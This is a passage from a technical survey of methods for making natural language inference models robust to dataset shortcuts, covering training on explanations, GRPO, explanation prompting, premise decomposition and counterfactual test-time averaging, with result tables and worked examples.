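Another approach is to train the model on explanations as well as labels. The e-SNLI dataset adds explanations written by crowdworkers to the SNLI pairs. In one pair, the premise describes a couple playing in the tide with their son, and the hypothesis is "The family is sitting down for dinner". The worker explained that the family can't do both at once.

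In 2022, Stacey, Belinkov and Rei used these explanations to guide a model's attention, the set of weights that determines how much each token contributes to the vector that the classifier head receives. A simple loss of this kind is:

loss = −ln *p* + *λ* Σ (*α*<sub>i</sub> − *e*<sub>i</sub>)²

Here *p* is the probability of the correct label, *α*<sub>i</sub> is the attention to token *i*, *e*<sub>i</sub> is the target taken from the explanation, and *λ* sets the penalty's strength. Suppose the explanation mentions "tide", "family", "sitting" and "dinner", so each has a target of 0.25. A model that puts 0.7 of its attention on "dinner" and 0.1 on each of the others has a penalty of 0.27*λ*. The penalty pushes the model to use the premise as well as the suspicious word in the hypothesis.

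Miralles-González, Huertas-Tato and colleagues (2025), in *Pushing the Boundary on Natural Language Inference*, report that this improved accuracy on the training distribution and outside it. But attention is only one step in the model's computation, so a model could attend to the right words and still combine them badly.

### Training models to write explanations

A generative model can learn from the explanations by writing them. Ross, Peters and Marasović (2022) tested this in *Does Self-Rationalization Improve Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* with six models from the T5, BART and GPT-2 families, ranging from 140 to 774 million parameters. They trained each model on 1,000 to 100,000 SNLI pairs, with five seeds per setting, and compared it with the same model trained only on labels.

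The models gave the label before the explanation, so an explanation can help only by changing what a model learns in training, not by helping it work out its answer at test time. Ross and colleagues included every pair twice, once with its explanation and once without, because this had worked better in early experiments.

The table shows how the explanations changed the accuracy of BART-large after training on 1,000 pairs. As a control, the researchers shuffled the explanations so that each one was matched with a different pair.

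| Test set | Labels only | With explanations | With shuffled explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI (ID) | 84.62 | +1.05 | −0.59 |
| SNLI pairs that people edited to change the label | 71.20 | +1.75 | −2.11 |
| Hard part of SNLI | 73.68 | +1.56 | −1.81 |
| SNLI pairs whose clues point to the wrong label | 73.82 | +2.04 | −2.51 |
| HANS | 50.18 | +0.44 | +0.86 |

The shuffled explanations lowered accuracy on everything except HANS, so the gain comes at least partly from the content of the explanations, not just from a harder training task. The gain is still small. In the fourth row, which has only 333 pairs, 2 points is about seven pairs. On HANS, the model does no better than guessing with or without explanations.

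The benefit of training on explanations tended to disappear or reverse with more training data. The explanations then lowered accuracy on the difficult SNLI pairs for every model except BART-large. They lowered both T5 models' accuracy on HANS at every training size. Within each family, the larger model usually benefited more, so explanations might help models like GPT-4o-mini. But the largest model tested had fewer than a billion parameters, and the trend may not hold for models like GPT-4o-mini.

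Much larger models may do better, but the evidence conflicts. According to Miralles-González and colleagues, Kavumba and colleagues trained models with 3 and 11 billion parameters in 2023 to give a label and then an explanation, and reported the best results at the time on ANLI and two other difficult test sets. Miralles-González's group tried to replicate this and got much lower scores. Kavumba's group hadn't released its code, so it isn't clear which result is wrong, but the original is too uncertain for a developer to rely on.

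### When a wrong explanation comes first

An explanation written before the label can make the answer better or worse. Zhou and Tan (2021), in *Investigating the Effect of Natural Language Explanations on Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, trained one BERT-based model to write an explanation and another to choose a label from the premise, hypothesis and explanation. They wrote explanations for the 118 templates used to generate HANS and trained the models on about four fifths of the templates, with between one and 16 examples per template.

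Models trained to explain their answers always did worse than a BERT classifier trained on labels alone, on both familiar and new templates. Training first on e-SNLI raised accuracy, but the classifier still did better.

The explanations were often nonsense. For the premise "the chaplains near the singer needed the author", the model's explanation mentioned psychologists, a musician and some illustrators, none of whom appear in the pair. When the test pairs used new vocabulary, 99% of BERT's explanations mentioned people or places that weren't in the input. Training BERT on e-SNLI beforehand reduced this to about 60%.

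Accuracy rose sharply when the researchers supplied the correct explanations instead. This doesn't prove that good explanations teach a model to reason, because the correct ones revealed the label. The phrase "we do not know" appeared only in explanations of non-entailments, so the classifier could have relied on that phrase alone.

Current language models write far better explanations than BERT did, so inventing psychologists is unlikely to be their main problem. But a fluent explanation can still be wrong, and a model that writes a wrong explanation before choosing a label may choose the wrong label as a result.

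### Explanations and 19 other datasets

Yang, Glockner and colleagues ran the broadest test of training on explanations in *Self-Rationalization in the Wild* (2025). They fine-tuned T5-Large and OLMo-7B, an open model, to give a label followed by an explanation. They trained on e-SNLI or on e-FEVER, a fact-checking dataset with explanations generated by GPT-3. They used the full dataset or up to 128 examples per label, and trained OLMo with LoRA.

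The 19 test sets are nine NLI sets, six fact-checking sets and four sets for judging whether a summary is faithful to its source. The scores are macro F1. For each label, F1 combines the share of the model's predictions of that label that are correct with the share of the label's true cases that the model finds. Macro F1 averages these scores over the labels.

| Model and training data | NLI | Fact-checking | Summaries | All 19 |
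|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5-Large, all of e-SNLI | 58.4 | 55.6 | 52.8 | 56.3 |
| T5-Large, all of e-FEVER | 55.7 | 58.4 | 57.1 | 56.9 |
| OLMo-7B, 128 per label from e-SNLI | 55.0 | 55.2 | 58.3 | 55.7 |
| OLMo-7B, 128 per label from e-FEVER | 61.0 | 64.2 | 66.8 | 63.2 |

For OLMo, e-FEVER was better by 7.5 points overall. Some of that lead is expected because e-FEVER is closer to the fact-checking sets, but OLMo also gained 6 points on the NLI sets. The inputs in e-FEVER are about three times as long as those in e-SNLI, which may help for the same reason that long generated premises helped GPT-4o-mini on ANLI.

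A model trained on e-SNLI to explain its answers still did much worse on other data, scoring 82.8 on e-SNLI's own test set and 54.3 on the others. The model trained on e-FEVER scored 58.9 on its own test set and 59.9 on the others. The researchers also report 69 for e-FEVER's own test set, so this model may lose some accuracy elsewhere too, but clearly less than the e-SNLI model.

These results don't isolate the effect of the explanations, because the study has no models trained on labels alone. T5 is also a poor model for testing generalisation, because its original training included MNLI and other NLI data.

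OLMo's explanations also became worse with more SNLI training. On a scale from 0 to 1, people gave an average of 0.64 to explanations from the model trained on 128 examples per label and 0.41 to those from the model trained on all of e-SNLI. They rated explanations only for pairs that the model had labelled correctly, so wrong labels can't account for the drop. LoRA had frozen OLMo's original weights, but Yang, Glockner and colleagues suggest that the model still forgot some of its earlier abilities.

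They also found that models which predicted labels more accurately wrote better explanations, according to an automatic score. The method partly builds in this relationship, because the score measures whether an explanation supports the correct label. An explanation that supports a wrong prediction will normally score low, even if it fits that prediction well.

### Rewarding the right label after written reasoning

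Reinforcement learning does not need human explanations. The model writes its own reasoning and then a label, and training rewards it when the label is right. Miralles-González and colleagues applied this to NLI with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), an algorithm that other researchers had used to train models for maths and code. They trained versions of Qwen2.5, an open model family, with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters.

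For each premise and hypothesis, the model writes a group of answers. GRPO compares the reward *r*<sub>i</sub> of each answer with the group's average reward:

*A*<sub>i</sub> = *r*<sub>i</sub> − mean(*r*)

Suppose the model writes eight answers for a premise-hypothesis pair, and each answer gets a reward of 1 if its label is right and 0 if it is wrong. If six are right, the average reward is 0.75. Each right answer then has an advantage of 0.25 and each wrong one has an advantage of −0.75, so training makes the six more likely and the two less likely. If all eight are right, every advantage is zero and the pair has no effect.

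The algorithm also limits how much the model can change. In a single update, it stops rewarding an increase in an answer's probability once that increase passes a set limit. A second term penalises the model for assigning its answers probabilities that differ from the untuned model's. This penalty restricts the model's behaviour rather than its weights, and should discourage the model from dropping its reasoning and guessing the label from a clue.

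GRPO also treats difficult pairs differently from ordinary training. If the model reaches the official label with probability *p*, ordinary training pushes up that label's score with strength 1 − *p*. The average reward is *p*, which rises at a rate of *p*(1 − *p*) as the label's score increases.

| Chance of reaching the official label | Push in ordinary training | Push with a reward |
|---|---|---|
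| 95% | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 5% | 0.95 | 0.05 |

The last row matters most for NLI. A good model will rarely agree with a wrong official label, and ordinary training changes the model most on those pairs. With a reward, that change almost disappears. If the model has a 5% chance of giving the wrong label, about two thirds of groups of eight answers will not contain it, and the model learns nothing from those groups. The reward concentrates training on pairs where the model is unsure, much as uncertainty sampling does, but it also gives little training on correctly labelled pairs that the model nearly always gets wrong.

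Miralles-González and colleagues report consistent gains over the untuned models on SNLI and MNLI, as well as on harder sets such as ANLI and HANS, so in-distribution accuracy doesn't seem to have fallen. A compressed version of the largest model, which needs 22 gigabytes of memory, beat the best published results on seven of 11 adversarial test sets. It beat them on all 11 if Kavumba's scores are replaced with those from the team's own replication.

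The results are encouraging, but they don't show that reinforcement learning prevents the losses seen in GPT-4o-mini. The researchers trained on ANLI, so it is no longer really out-of-distribution, and HANS is the better evidence. They prompted the trained models to reason before giving a label. If they used the same prompt for the untuned models, the comparison is fairer than the one for GPT-4o-mini, which reasoned before fine-tuning but not after.

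A more direct test would be to train Qwen on SNLI alone, once with GRPO and once to give the label directly, and compare both models with the untuned one on Stacey's eleven other datasets. The GRPO model might still lose accuracy on those datasets because its reward depends on SNLI's labels. A model that learns SNLI's labeling conventions for borderline pairs gets more reward, and it may just learn to write reasoning that justifies those conventions.

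### Explanations in the prompt

A developer can also use explanations without training. In a method from He and colleagues (2024), a language model writes an explanation for each solved example in the prompt, and the model being tested then explains its own answer before giving it. *Exploring Explanations Improves the Robustness of In-Context Learning* (Honda and Oka, 2025) extends this method by having the model write three explanations for each pair, one in favour of each label, and then choose the label with the best support.

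The idea is that a model that has written a case only for "entailment" will probably answer "entailment". If it writes a case for every label before answering, the arguments for the other labels can also affect its choice, but this makes the answer much longer.

The table gives accuracy for GPT-4o, a larger model than GPT-4o-mini, with eight solved examples in the prompt. The last row also includes three difficult sets that the table doesn't list separately.

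| Test set | Labels only | One explanation | An explanation for every label |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 90.95 | 90.00 | 90.25 |
| HANS | 88.05 | 86.35 | 88.85 |
| ANLI round 1 | 70.67 | 75.58 | 77.40 |
| ANLI round 2 | 61.05 | 63.87 | 67.61 |
| ANLI round 3 | 61.58 | 65.07 | 67.70 |
| Average of seven sets other than SNLI | 73.35 | 76.01 | 78.06 |

Explaining every label raised the average score on the harder sets by almost 5 points and lowered the SNLI score by less than a point. The solved examples for the ANLI tests came from ANLI's first round, so those scores are partly in-distribution. The other tests used solved examples from SNLI.

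Explanations don't help every model. With a single explanation, Gemini 1.5 Pro's accuracy on SNLI fell from 89.8% to 85.7%. When GPT-4o explained both possible labels while detecting duplicate questions, it lost 4.8 points on ordinary pairs but gained 5.7 on the deliberately confusing pairs in PAWS. So gains on hard data can come with losses on ordinary data even when no weights change.

These scores also suggest roughly how much GPT-4o-mini might have lost just by answering without reasoning. One explanation raised GPT-4o's accuracy on ANLI by an average of 3.7 points. Across the same three rounds, GPT-4o-mini lost an average of 6.6 points in the comparison by Stacey and colleagues. If reasoning helps the smaller model as much, its absence would explain more than half of that loss. The two models and their prompts differ, so this is only a guess.

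For some developers, a better model with a better prompt may be the simplest alternative to fine-tuning. GPT-4o came within about 2 points of the fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini on SNLI and, with three explanations, scored about 11 points higher on ANLI. But GPT-4o costs more per answer, and the long explanations add to that cost.

### Splitting the premise into facts

Long premises, such as ANLI's passages, give a model many chances to overlook or misread something. In 2024, Joe Stacey and colleagues had a language model split each premise into a list of facts, so that an NLI model could compare the hypothesis with one fact at a time. Fixed rules then combine the results into one label. In a simple version, the pair is a contradiction if any fact contradicts the hypothesis. Otherwise it is an entailment if any fact entails the hypothesis, and neutral if none does.

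This makes it easy to see which fact decided the label, but it can miss inferences that need more than one fact. In the earlier bakery example, the hypothesis about the oven follows only from combining the opening time with the time of the first loaves, so the rules would label it "neutral".

Using the generated facts directly can lower accuracy. The researchers got better results by generating the facts in several stages and including them in the NLI model's training. Their best version therefore changes the weights, although a developer could try the basic version with prompts alone.

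### Averaging over edited inputs

If a developer knows which shortcut a model uses, averaging can cancel it at test time. Matton, Picard and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models*, have a second model edit each input so that it contains every possible value of the shortcut. The prediction is then a weighted average over the edited versions:

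*f*(*x*) = Σ *w*<sub>s</sub> *m*(*x*<sub>s</sub>)

Here *x*<sub>s</sub> is the input with shortcut value *s*, *m* is the model's probability for one of two labels, and the weights *w*<sub>s</sub> add up to one.

In one of their experiments, the model decides whether a biography describes an attorney or a paralegal. The person's gender was a strong but misleading clue in the training data. Suppose biography A has a 70% chance of describing an attorney based on its content alone, and biography B has a 40% chance. If 95% of the attorneys in the training data were men and 95% of the paralegals were women, the model's predictions should be roughly as follows.

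| Biography | As a man | As a woman | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.98 | 0.11 | 0.54 |
| B | 0.93 | 0.03 | 0.48 |

Without the averaging, the model would rank B above A if B were a man and A a woman. The averages restore the correct order, though they are too close to 0.5. Matton and colleagues prove that any fixed weights preserve the correct order under their assumptions. To get better probabilities, they weight each version by the probability the model assigns to its text.

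They fine-tuned six open models on data with such a shortcut and then reversed the shortcut in the test data. On the biographies, the models ranked a random pair, one from each occupation, correctly with probability 0.27 or 0.38, depending on the training method. Their procedure for choosing the weights raised this to 0.93 and 0.95, about as good as training on balanced data. In another experiment, the models graded maths solutions, and the misleading clue was a user's opinion of the solution. The procedure raised the score there from below 0.08 to about 0.7.

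They didn't test the method on NLI, where it would be harder to apply. Changing a person's gender leaves the occupation the same, but removing "nobody" from a hypothesis usually changes the right label. Many of SNLI's other clues are also part of the sentence's meaning. The method would suit hypothesis length better, because an editor can often lengthen a sentence without adding information. Averaging also wouldn't correct a labelling habit, since there is nothing in the input to edit.

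### Access that each method needs

A customer can train a model on explanations through an ordinary fine-tuning API by uploading written explanations as training examples. If the API doesn't return answer probabilities, the customer could estimate them by asking for each answer many times, but this would be slow and expensive. The table also includes the main methods for choosing data and changing the loss.

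| Method | Weights or control of training | Answer probabilities | API alone is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training the head first, LoRA, prompt tuning | Yes | No | No |
| Averaging old and new weights | Yes | No | No |
| Discounting shortcuts in the loss | Yes | No | No |
| Supervising attention | Yes | No | No |
| GRPO | Yes, unless the provider offers reinforcement learning | No | Usually not |
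| Training on written explanations | No | No | Yes |
| Difficulty scores, joined hypotheses, generated pairs | No | No | Yes |
| Uncertainty sampling | No | Yes | Only if it returns probabilities |
| Explanations in the prompt | No | No | Yes |
| Splitting the premise, without training | No | No | Yes |
| Averaging over edits, fixed weights | No | Yes | Only if it returns probabilities |
| Averaging over edits, weighted by likelihood | No | Yes, for the input text as well | Rarely |
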